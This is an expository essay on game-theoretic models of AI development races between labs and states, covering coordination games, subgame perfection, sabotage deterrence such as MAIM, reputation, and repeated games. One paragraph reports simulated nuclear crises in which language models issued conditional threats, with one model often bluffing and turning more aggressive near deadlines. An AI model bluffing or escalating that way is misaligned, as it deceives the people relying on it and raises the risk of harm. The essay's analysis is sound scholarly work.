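# Subgame perfection and forward induction in sequential models of AI races

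## Race games played in steps and why they have several equilibria

A race game is a mathematical model of rivals who develop the same technology and each decide how fast to go. Going faster improves a developer's chance of arriving first but raises the chance of an accident that hurts everybody. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts use these models to think about the companies and states that build artificial intelligence, especially whether any of them would hold back without a government forcing them to.

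A race game often has two equilibria, or stable outcomes. With the same rivals and the same stakes, both mutual restraint and an all-out race can be stable. Game theorists use stricter tests, called refinements, to discard implausible equilibria, and two of these bear on races. Subgame perfection discards equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. Under forward induction, a player infers a rival's intentions from sacrifices the rival has already made.

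### Two laboratories

The players in this game are two AI laboratories, Lab 1 and Lab 2, with models of about equal ability. For the coming year, each lab can either restrain, which means slowing down or keeping to safety requirements, or race, which means developing at full speed. A payoff is a number for how good a player considers a result. Lab 1 picks a row, Lab 2 picks a column, and Lab 1's payoff is listed first.

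| | Lab 2 restrains | Lab 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab 1 races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both labs show restraint, they release safe products and share the market. If only Lab 1 races, it takes the market, but the risk of disaster offsets part of its gain, so its payoff is 3. Lab 2 loses the market, faces the same risk, and gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and both still face the risk.

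A strategy is a plan for what a player will do at every point it might reach. When each lab moves once, without seeing the other's choice, its strategy is a single move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both labs restrain, a lab that switches to racing lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. If both race, a lab that switches to restraint lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. If one restrains and the other races, either would gain by switching alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and a game with this property is called a coordination game.

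The classic version is Rousseau's stag hunt. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes two hunters who can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can desert and catch a hare alone. The hunters are in a Nash equilibrium if both hunt the stag or if both hunt hares, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine which outcome to expect.

### How sure a lab has to be

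Both labs get 4 if both restrain and only 2 if both race, but a lab that doubts its rival may still race because restraint is riskier. Let *p* be the probability Lab 1 assigns to Lab 2 restraining. Lab 1's expected payoff is 4*p* from restraining and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. The two are equal when *p* is two thirds. A lab that thinks its rival is 60% likely to restrain should therefore race, since it expects 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from restraint.

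(There is in fact a third equilibrium, in which each lab restrains with probability exactly two thirds. It is a knife edge: the smallest shift of opinion sends both labs to one side or the other.)

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called this kind of safety risk dominance. One test is to suppose that the rival chooses by tossing a coin. Restraint then averages 2 and racing averages 2.5, so racing risk-dominates. Another test, which *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) applies to the stag hunt, is to multiply together what the two players would lose by deserting each equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates. Each lab loses 1 by deserting mutual restraint and 2 by deserting mutual racing, so the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 2 = 4, and racing risk-dominates again. Moderate doubt on each side is therefore enough to produce a race, even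 if neither lab is greedy or hostile.

### Changing one number

If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Against a lab that restrains, racing yields 5 and restraint yields 4. Against a lab that races, racing yields 2 and restraint yields 0. Racing is better in both cases, so restraint is a dominated strategy and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Both labs would still prefer 4 each to 2 each, but trust cannot get them there, because even a lab certain that its rival will restrain does better by racing.

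One game changes into the other when the prize for racing alone, *t*, reaches 4. Restraint is worthwhile for a lab only if it is at least 2/(6 − *t*) confident that its rival will also hold back. This threshold is two thirds when *t* is 3, four fifths when *t* is 3.5, and certainty when *t* is 4. Above 4, restraint is not worthwhile at any level of confidence.

A refinement rules out some of a game's equilibria but cannot add new ones. In the coordination game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and a good enough argument may single it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both sides to race, so getting restraint requires changing the game, for instance by repeating it without a known end or by penalizing racing.

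### Which game the AI race resembles

So it matters a lot whether real developers face a 3 or a 5, and people disagree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that months of delay could leave a country permanently behind, and that any arms-control equilibrium would be extremely unstable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the dominant strategy, and then reject that argument.

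*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thought on most economic and military tasks. The first to reach AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. At equal pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger of an AI that nobody controls, of misuse or of war. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better odds and loses *c*. Despite the report's title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the gain is larger than the loss. When the loss is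 larger, it is a coordination game.

As an invented example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* a quarter, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 2. Two countries at baseline expect 6 each. With a shared cost of 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 7, so mutual restraint breaks down. With a shared cost of 3 it expects only 5, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. When the cost is between 2 and 4, restraint is an equilibrium, but accelerating is still the safer choice for a country unsure what its rival will do. Restraint becomes risk-dominant only when the cost exceeds 4, twice the gain from accelerating alone.

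Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model however large *c* grows. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries bear the cost anyway, so slowing down would only give up the lead. This result assumes that one reckless developer is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list as an assumption that could be changed.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume otherwise. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses accepts none. When states judge a catastrophe bad enough, each prefers to pause even against a rival that races, and the race equilibrium disappears. When they judge it mild, and especially when they are neck and neck, only racing is stable. In between, the game is either a coordination game or a lopsided one in which the front-runner pauses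 while the laggard races. A symmetric table like the one above cannot represent the lopsided case, and real laboratories are rarely level. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited now but growing.

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the coordination game with a shorter argument. If nobody builds a superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A side that builds alone either wins or, with some probability, loses control and dooms everyone. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. At a 10% chance of doom, the expected gain, 0.9 × 1, equals the expected loss, 0.1 × 9. Above 10%, nobody wants to be the lone builder, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. The essay correctly notes that this threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, so the fear of losing is not enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

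The fear of losing determines how much trust restraint requires, though not whether restraint is an equilibrium. If losing is as bad as winning is good, pausing becomes risk-dominant only when the chance of doom passes 18%, and if losing is three times as bad as that, the threshold is 25%. In the second case, if the chance of doom is between 10% and 25%, Aschenbrenner could concede that the game is a stag hunt and still expect both sides to race.

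One reader replied to the essay that a person in power may see a fast route to superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Such a person values winning far more, which raises the threshold for restraint. The threshold reaches 50% when winning is as good as doom is bad.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing from the racers' own premise that superintelligence would overpower any military on Earth. If so, rivals have reason to attack the project before it finishes, and a loss of control would threaten the state that built it. They add that even a system under firm control would concentrate power dangerously at home. States that accept the premise should prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and it has the structure of the coordination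 game.

Whether a race is a dilemma can also depend on whether one counts a single round or the whole race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player gets 2 in a round when both develop unsafely and only 1 when both develop safely. Within a single round there is no dilemma, because unsafe play is better for each player and for the pair. But unsafe play also builds up a private risk of disaster over the rounds. Once the maximum risk passes about 13%, the pair does better over the whole race by staying safe, although each player is still tempted to develop unsafely in every round.

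None of these works measures a payoff. They mostly agree that restraint can be stable if the shared danger is large relative to the advantage of being first, but they disagree about whether the danger is that large. Players' behaviour also depends on what they believe about the danger, and Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides believe the same thing. It seems fair to say that there is a real possibility that AI races are coordination games, but that nobody has shown they are.

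### From one move to many

All the tables so far describe a single simultaneous choice. So does the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which later work treats as the foundation of the field. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the top score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level; otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* stands for enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

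With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, the formulas give a higher chance of disaster when teams know each other's capabilities. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If all capabilities are public, the stronger team keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, and the chance of disaster averages two thirds.

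But the teams in this model never observe one another's actions. They know at most one another's capabilities, and each chooses its safety level once, so no team can slow down, watch what happens and speed up again. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others, but only to illustrate how teams might reach the equilibrium. They set aside modelling this process in a footnote.

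*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which firms can respond to each other's moves. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. A firm's strategy sets its speed at each moment for every possible history of the race up to then. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing (developing no faster than safety progress allows) is not. When the risk is high, permanent pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, because a firm's best choice depends on how its rival will respond. Slowing down only gives away a firm's lead if the rival will race regardless, but it can bring lasting safety if the rival will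 stop once it has caught up.

In a variant of the model, a firm's new system stays internal for a fixed period before the rival can see it. A longer period makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that stops pacing can build a larger lead before the rival responds.

The smallest game in which one lab can respond to the other has two steps. Lab 1 makes its choice for the year, then Lab 2 sees that choice and makes its own. Game theorists draw this as a tree with one fork for Lab 1, a fork for Lab 2 on each of the two branches, and four ends with the payoffs of the coordination game. A subgame is what remains of a game from a point at which everyone knows all that has happened. Each of Lab 2's forks begins a subgame, and the whole game counts as one too. If Lab 2 could not see Lab 1's choice, it could not tell its two forks apart, and neither would begin a subgame. The labs would then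 be playing the game in the original table, even though Lab 1 had moved months earlier.

Lab 2's strategy must now specify a move at both forks, including the one that play never reaches, so Lab 2 has four strategies. As before, Lab 1's payoff comes first.

| Lab 2's plan | Lab 1 restrains | Lab 1 races |
|---|---|---|
| Always restrain | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Copy Lab 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Do the opposite of Lab 1 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
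| Always race | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If the payoff for racing alone were 5, moving in turn would change nothing, because Lab 2 would race whatever Lab 1 did, and Lab 1, foreseeing this, would race too. If the payoff is 3, the game has three Nash equilibria. In the first, Lab 1 restrains and Lab 2 would restrain whatever Lab 1 did. In the second, Lab 1 restrains and Lab 2 copies Lab 1's move. In the third, Lab 1 races and Lab 2 would race whatever Lab 1 did.

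In the racing equilibrium, Lab 1 races because it expects Lab 2 to race in any case, and racing is the best response to that expectation. Lab 2's plan to race even against a restrained rival doesn't lower its payoff, because Lab 1 never restrains. Yet if Lab 1 did restrain, Lab 2 would get 4 from restraint and 3 from racing, so it would have no reason to go through with the plan. This is still a Nash equilibrium, because each lab's strategy is a best response to the other's. Subgame perfection rules it out by also requiring each lab's choice to be optimal at decision points that are never reached.

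## Subgame perfection and threats that would not be carried out

Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965, in a German paper about firms that compete on price while their customers are slow to switch. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Lab 2's plan to race no matter what Lab 1 does is part of a Nash equilibrium, but not of a subgame-perfect one.

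In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten judged this definition too weak because it left difficulties in the unreached parts of some games. Games with hidden moves, for instance, have few subgames to test. He therefore supposed that every player has a tiny chance of making each possible mistake, so that play could reach any point, and kept only the equilibria that survive as this chance shrinks to zero. Economists call this trembling-hand perfection. When everyone sees every move, the 1965 definition is usually enough.

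### A sabotage game

Two states, A and B, are developing advanced AI. A is slightly ahead and moves first. If A shows restraint, each state gets a payoff of 3. If A races, B sees this and can either accept defeat, which gives A 4 and B 1, or sabotage A's project, which leaves both with 0.

| | B would accept | B would sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

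Suppose B announces that it will sabotage any attempt to race. If A believes this, A restrains, because a payoff of 3 is better than 0. Even if A is unsure, it restrains as long as it puts the chance of sabotage above one in four. B has no reason to drop the plan, since it never has to act on it, so restraint under threat of sabotage is a Nash equilibrium. In the other Nash equilibrium in the table, A races and B accepts.

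Backward induction solves a game from its last decision to its first. B moves last here. Once A has raced, B gets 1 by accepting and 0 by sabotaging, so B accepts. A can work this out in advance, so it compares 3 from restraint with 4 from racing, and races. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, A races and B accepts. B ends up with 1 because its threat to sabotage was not believable. The same test applies to a vow never to stop racing and to grim trigger, the threat to race forever once a rival has raced.

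Suppose B's payoff from losing the race is −1 instead of 1. If A races, B gets −1 by accepting and 0 by sabotaging, so it sabotages. A foresees this and restrains, and both get 3. Lowering B's payoff from losing makes B better off because A now believes B's threat to sabotage.

So the threat is credible only if losing the race is worse for B than the consequences of sabotage. Fear of losing made each side quicker to race in the one-shot simultaneous games, but here the follower's fear restrains the leader.

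### Deterring a rush to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrent of this kind, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if a state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals sabotage the project. Each state expects this and so does not try.

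The argument mainly assumes that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it, and that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, pointing to data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, lax security at most laboratories, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

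In the sabotage game, the first premise puts B's payoff from losing well below 0, and the second is that sabotage works at little loss to the saboteur. If both are true, restraint is the subgame-perfect outcome. A forum post, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, claims that the proposal produces no Nash equilibrium, which is too strong because the game with the −1 payoff has one. The better objections concern the numbers used in the game.

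Several critics doubt that losing would be so bad. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that even very capable AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear state that hides and disperses its weapons, so the winner would have only limited power to coerce such a state. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, none of which would give one country total dominance. If these critics are right, B's payoff from losing is closer to 1 than to −1, and B accepts.

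Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one. They add that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about where their research is going. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the credibility of the threat depend on a forecast of how fast AI will progress.

Leaders' beliefs also matter, because a payoff in the game is what a player expects, and the other side has to guess it. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, says that leaders' beliefs about AI affect deterrence more than the real rate of progress does. Leaders may or may not take superintelligence seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, and says it is hard to imagine a state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something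 that looks harmless.

### Whether sabotage would pay

Wildeford and Delaney also argue that rivals could be too frightened to carry out the sabotage. The United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

This objection also relies on a threat, A's retaliation, which has to be one that A would carry out. Someone who doubts that B would risk war over a data centre should also doubt that A would. Suppose B's payoff from losing is still −1, but the game has a third step. After B sabotages, A can either absorb the damage, which leaves both with 0, or retaliate, which leaves both with −2. By backward induction, A absorbs the damage because 0 is better than −2. B therefore sabotages if A races, so A restrains.

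But sabotage is worth it only if B puts the chance that A retaliates below one half. If war is worth −20 instead of −2, that chance must be below 5%. When nuclear weapons are involved, even a small doubt about A's self-control could deter B.

Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest reply to critics is that the proposal is a form of preemption and should not be held to the standards of nuclear retaliation. A state that has suffered a nuclear attack gains little by striking back because the harm is already done, but a state that sabotages an unfinished project prevents a future harm, so it has a reason to carry out its threat. They also argue that the threat works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project is what deters a developer. Anonymity would also help B, since A would not know whom to punish.

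*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model that helps explain why a race might need such a threat. It first considers a nuclear standoff, where π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it does not, and *k* is a fixed cost of acting. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than (*k* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With *k* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must exceed 102 when π is 0.5, and 910 when π is 0.1. A more destructive war or a more secure enemy arsenal therefore makes a strike less attractive.

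In the model's race to AGI, the threshold does not depend on *D*, because a player cannot make a global catastrophe less likely by waiting and there is no credible second strike. The expected size of the disaster therefore does not deter anyone from racing. Sabotage would restore a penalty that falls only on the racer, provided the rival acts before the project is finished.

### Whether sabotage would work

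A credible threat can still fail to deter. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, and A wins the race as before if it fails. If B's payoff from losing is −1, B risks nothing by trying sabotage, so it carries out the threat. A expects 4(1 − *s*) from racing and 3 from restraint, so it races if *s* is below a quarter.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives reasons to think *s* is low. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model if somebody corrupts its training. Stuxnet, the computer worm built to wreck Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. In war games the institute describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides without stopping either. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's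 homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The required value of *s* also rises with the prize. If winning the race is worth 40 to A instead of 4, A restrains only if sabotage succeeds more than 92% of the time. This is a problem for the proposal, because the belief that superintelligence decides everything makes B's threat credible but also makes winning more attractive to A. MIRI similarly argues that merely delaying a state that expects to dominate the world is unlikely to deter it. Threatening wider attacks would increase A's potential losses, but it would also bring back the danger of war and the doubts about whether B would carry out the threat.

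Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even against a state that won't be deterred, because the state has to spend money on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions to others. They may be right, but slowing a racer down achieves less than persuading it to restrain itself.

Some proposals would lower *s* on purpose. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making the country's AI sector more resilient. In the sabotage game, such measures make B less tempted to attack, but they also remove A's reason to restrain itself. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one worries more about the war or the race.

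### Whether the rival can see

The game assumes that B sees A racing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions this. Satellites and spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is much harder to see. The article's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025.

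Deterrence weakens when a state fails to sabotage a rival that races, and also when it sabotages one that restrains, because restraint then offers less protection. Suppose B sabotages half the time when A races and, because of false alarms, 20% of the time when A restrains. A expects 4 × 0.5 = 2 from racing and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from restraint, so it restrains. If false alarms rise to 40%, restraint is worth only 1.8 and A races.

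Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to notice and act. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. The United States has never said exactly what would trigger a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats of sabotage will push states to accept inspections, which would make violations easier to see. MIRI finds this circular, because a threat tied to a line that B cannot monitor will not be strong enough to win the inspections needed to monitor it.

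*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the conditions as narrow. Security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other private groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. The paper also leaves open whether world leaders would carry out aggressive sabotage.

### Making a threat credible

If B's payoff from losing is 1, B's threat fails because everybody knows B would rather accept. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player in this position can gain by limiting its own freedom. Suppose B's leaders stake their careers on a public vow to sabotage, which lowers their payoff from accepting by 2, from 1 to −1. Sabotage becomes the better choice, so A restrains and the leaders never suffer the loss. B could go further and hand the decision to an automatic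 system, which would leave its leaders no chance to reconsider.

B has to commit first, and A has to know about it. If A has already raced too far to turn back, B is committed to an action that harms both states. A could also commit first, for example by promising massive retaliation, which Wildeford and Delaney mention as an alternative to accepting MAIM. An automatic system would also react to a false alarm as if it were real.

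In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look at the opposite commitment, an American promise not to crush other countries after winning the race. They follow Selten in treating a commitment as credible if keeping it would be rational when the time comes. Making the promise public adds a penalty for breaking it, such as lost reputation, but the penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise. When the gain is world dominance, ordinary political embarrassment probably isn't enough. B's vow to sabotage needs a smaller penalty, one larger than the difference between B's payoffs from accepting and sabotaging, which is 1 in this game. If sabotage is likely to start a war, though, the difference becomes enormous.

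Schelling's other suggestion was the threat that leaves something to chance. A state that would never choose a war may still take a step that could lead to one. Suppose B's payoff from losing is −1, clean sabotage is impossible, and war is worth −10 to both. B will not start a war to avoid losing, but it can stop ships that carry A's chips, with a 10% chance that the confrontation leads to war. If A gives way when war is avoided, and both return to a payoff of 3, B expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, which is better than −1. With these payoffs, the step is worth taking at any risk of war below about 31%. If A expects B to repeat the step for as long as A races, A does best to restrain from the start.

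However, this contest has another subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which A keeps racing because it expects B to back down, and B never takes the step because it expects A to keep racing. Backward induction does not determine which state gives way. The method also works only if the risk of war is real, so a government that uses it often enough will eventually end up at war. MAIM's escalation ladder, which runs from covert interference to open attacks, has the same strengths and weaknesses. Threats to take small early steps are more credible, but those steps give A time to protect its project.

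### Reputation and the chain-store paradox

A state might also carry out a costly threat now so that others believe its later threats. Selten examined this idea in 1978 using a model of a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it stays out, the chain gets 5 and the rival gets 1. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives both 0.

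In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it shares the market. The rival in the nineteenth town knows that a fight there cannot affect the twentieth, so it expects the chain to share there too. The same reasoning applies in each earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain earns 40. Yet fighting the first few rivals to scare off the rest seems the obvious strategy. If the chain fought three and the next fourteen stayed out, it would earn 76 in total, even if it shared the market in the last three towns. Selten accepted the logic but said that he would follow the deterrence strategy himself if he ran the chain, which is why he called it a paradox.

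David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little uncertainty resolves the chain-store paradox. If rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars and will always fight, an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market would reveal that it is ordinary. In the last town, a rival stays out only if it thinks the chance of meeting a fighter is above a half. This threshold falls to a quarter one town earlier, an eighth the town before that, and so on. With Selten's payoffs, an initial chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep rivals out of the first eleven towns.

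Reputation helps less in an AI race, because it is weakest in the last town and the decisive moment of a race may be like the last town. Patell and Guest make a related point about promises, which states usually enforce through repeated dealings. A state that has lost to a superintelligent rival may have no further dealings with it. A reputation for sabotage also requires some actual sabotage, and the victim learns from each attack what to protect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question.

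Simulated nuclear crises between language models provide a little evidence on reputation. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and acted more consistently. Opponents considered this record when they judged whether a threat was credible, yet the two models' threats succeeded at about the same rate. In the games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and beat Claude all three times. Simulations with language models are weak evidence about governments, but these suggest that a rival's past bluffs are a poor guide to what it will do when time is running out.

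### Rationality after a surprise

Backward induction assumes that everyone will be rational from every point in the game onwards, including points that rational players would never reach. Game theorists such as Ken Binmore and Philip Reny have questioned whether this assumption makes sense.

In the game where A can retaliate, B gets −1 from losing, and retaliation leaves both with −2. Backward induction predicts that A will restrain. If A races anyway, B is supposed to sabotage, on the assumption that A will not retaliate because retaliation would hurt A. But that assumption comes from the theory that was just wrong about A. If B now thinks A is more than 50% likely to retaliate, B does better to accept. If A expects this response, racing gives A 4, so racing was a good move.

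The game without retaliation does not have this problem, because B's choice after A races depends only on B's own payoffs, whatever B thinks of A's judgement. The objection matters only when a player has to predict what another player will do after that other player has already made an unexpected move.

One answer, Selten's trembling hand, is to treat the surprise as a slip that gives no information about later moves. Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that if it is common knowledge that all players are rational, play in games of this kind follows backward induction. But a player who has seen a move that backward induction ruled out can no longer assume that common knowledge, so the proof does not determine what B should believe.

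A slip could plausibly explain a single careless move, but it is a much less plausible explanation for years of spending billions on data centres. B has more reason to suspect A made a deliberate choice, perhaps because A considers the threat a bluff or believes its project can survive an attack. These explanations lead to different predictions about what A will do next, so B has to work out which one best fits A's past spending.

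## When the threat to resume racing can sustain restraint

B's threat in the sabotage game was doubtful because carrying it out could leave B worse off than giving in. The threat to resume racing does not have this weakness in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab would want to race anyway. The remaining doubts are whether the punishment would come in time and whether the labs would keep it up once it was hurting both of them.

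### Repeating the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the two labs play the prisoner's dilemma once a year with no known end. As before, each gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race, while a lab that races alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under grim trigger, a lab restrains until either lab races and then races forever. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 next year is worth to a lab this year.

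A lab that always restrains gets 4 every year, for a discounted total of 4/(1 − δ). A lab that races gets 5 this year and 2 in every later year, because its rival never restrains again, for a total of 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when δ is at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3. The numerator is the gain from racing alone for a year, and the denominator is the gap between racing alone and racing together. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of repeated play between people and AI, uses the same formula. Its payoffs give a threshold of 0.35, well below the discount factor of 0.8 in its games.

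The discount factor can also include the chance that the game ends. If a lab values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, and the game has a chance *h* of ending before then, δ is 0.9(1 − *h*). Restraint can be sustained until *h* passes 63%.

Grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, while nobody has raced, restraint is worth more to each lab than a year of racing alone. Once somebody has raced, each lab expects the other to race every year, and its best reply is to race too.

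But the same reasoning makes racing from the first year an equilibrium too, at any discount factor. *Playing Against the Machine* makes this point and adds that the outcome depends on what each player expects of the other, which communication can change. There are many other equilibria, some of them unfair. The folk theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that give each of them more than it can guarantee itself. Each lab can guarantee itself 2 by racing. Lab 1 could therefore race alone every third year while Lab 2 always restrained, for averages of about 4.3 and 2.7, and Lab 2 would accept this because the alternative is 2.

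### A known last year

If both labs know that the race will end after ten years, grim trigger fails for the same reason that the chain store could not deter its rivals. Neither lab can punish what happens in the tenth year, so both race then. Since they will race in the tenth year whatever happens in the ninth, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Racing every year is therefore the only subgame-perfect outcome, however patient the labs are. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, covers the two games together.

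The argument depends on the last year having only one equilibrium. Suppose the race lasts two years. The first year is the prisoner's dilemma, but by the second the systems are so dangerous that a lab that races alone gets only 3, which makes that year the coordination game. The labs can plan to restrain in the first year, then restrain in the second if both did so in the first and race otherwise. A lab that follows the plan gets 4 + 4 = 8, while one that races in the first year gets 5 + 2 = 7. Both labs restraining and both labs racing are equilibria of the second year, so the plan is subgame perfect, and it sustains restraint in the first year even though racing is the dominant move in that year's game.

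Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that when the same game is repeated a known and large enough number of times, subgame-perfect play can, under weak conditions, come close to any average payoffs that the folk theorem would allow. Roughly, the one-shot game must have more than one equilibrium, and the players must care which of them they end up in. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so it doesn't meet these conditions. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, worked out exactly when the result holds.

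A more radical way to deal with the incentive to defect in the last year is to change the definition of equilibrium. In *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), a player follows a rule such as grim trigger with the same probability at every point where it applies. A player therefore cannot plan to keep the rule for nine years and break it in the tenth, because any change in the last year's probability changes it in every year. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger is then an equilibrium in any game of at least three rounds. This may describe how people play such games in practice, since many cooperate until near the end. It is less persuasive for a laboratory that knows when the race will end, because its board can decide separately what to do in the last year.

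AI developers probably don't know when their competition will end, and this uncertainty helps sustain restraint. But one of them may be able to end the competition, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

### Winning before the punishment arrives

Every year of the repeated game starts from the same position, whereas capabilities persist in a race. When the punishment begins, a lab that has raced for a year still has what it built, which may be enough to win.

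Let δ be 0.9. Suppose that a lab racing alone wins outright within the year with probability *q*. Victory is worth 100, counted from the following year, and it ends the game, because the loser can no longer do anything to hurt the winner. If the lab does not win, both race from then on at 2 a year, which is worth 20 at the start of the following year. (The 2 already includes each lab's chances in a level race.) Racing alone is then worth

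5 + 0.9 × [100*q* + 20(1 − *q*)] = 23 + 72*q*.

Permanent restraint is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. Defecting is worth the same when *q*, the probability that a defection wins the race, is 17/72, or about 0.24. Above that threshold, grim trigger no longer deters defection. If victory is worth 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.02.

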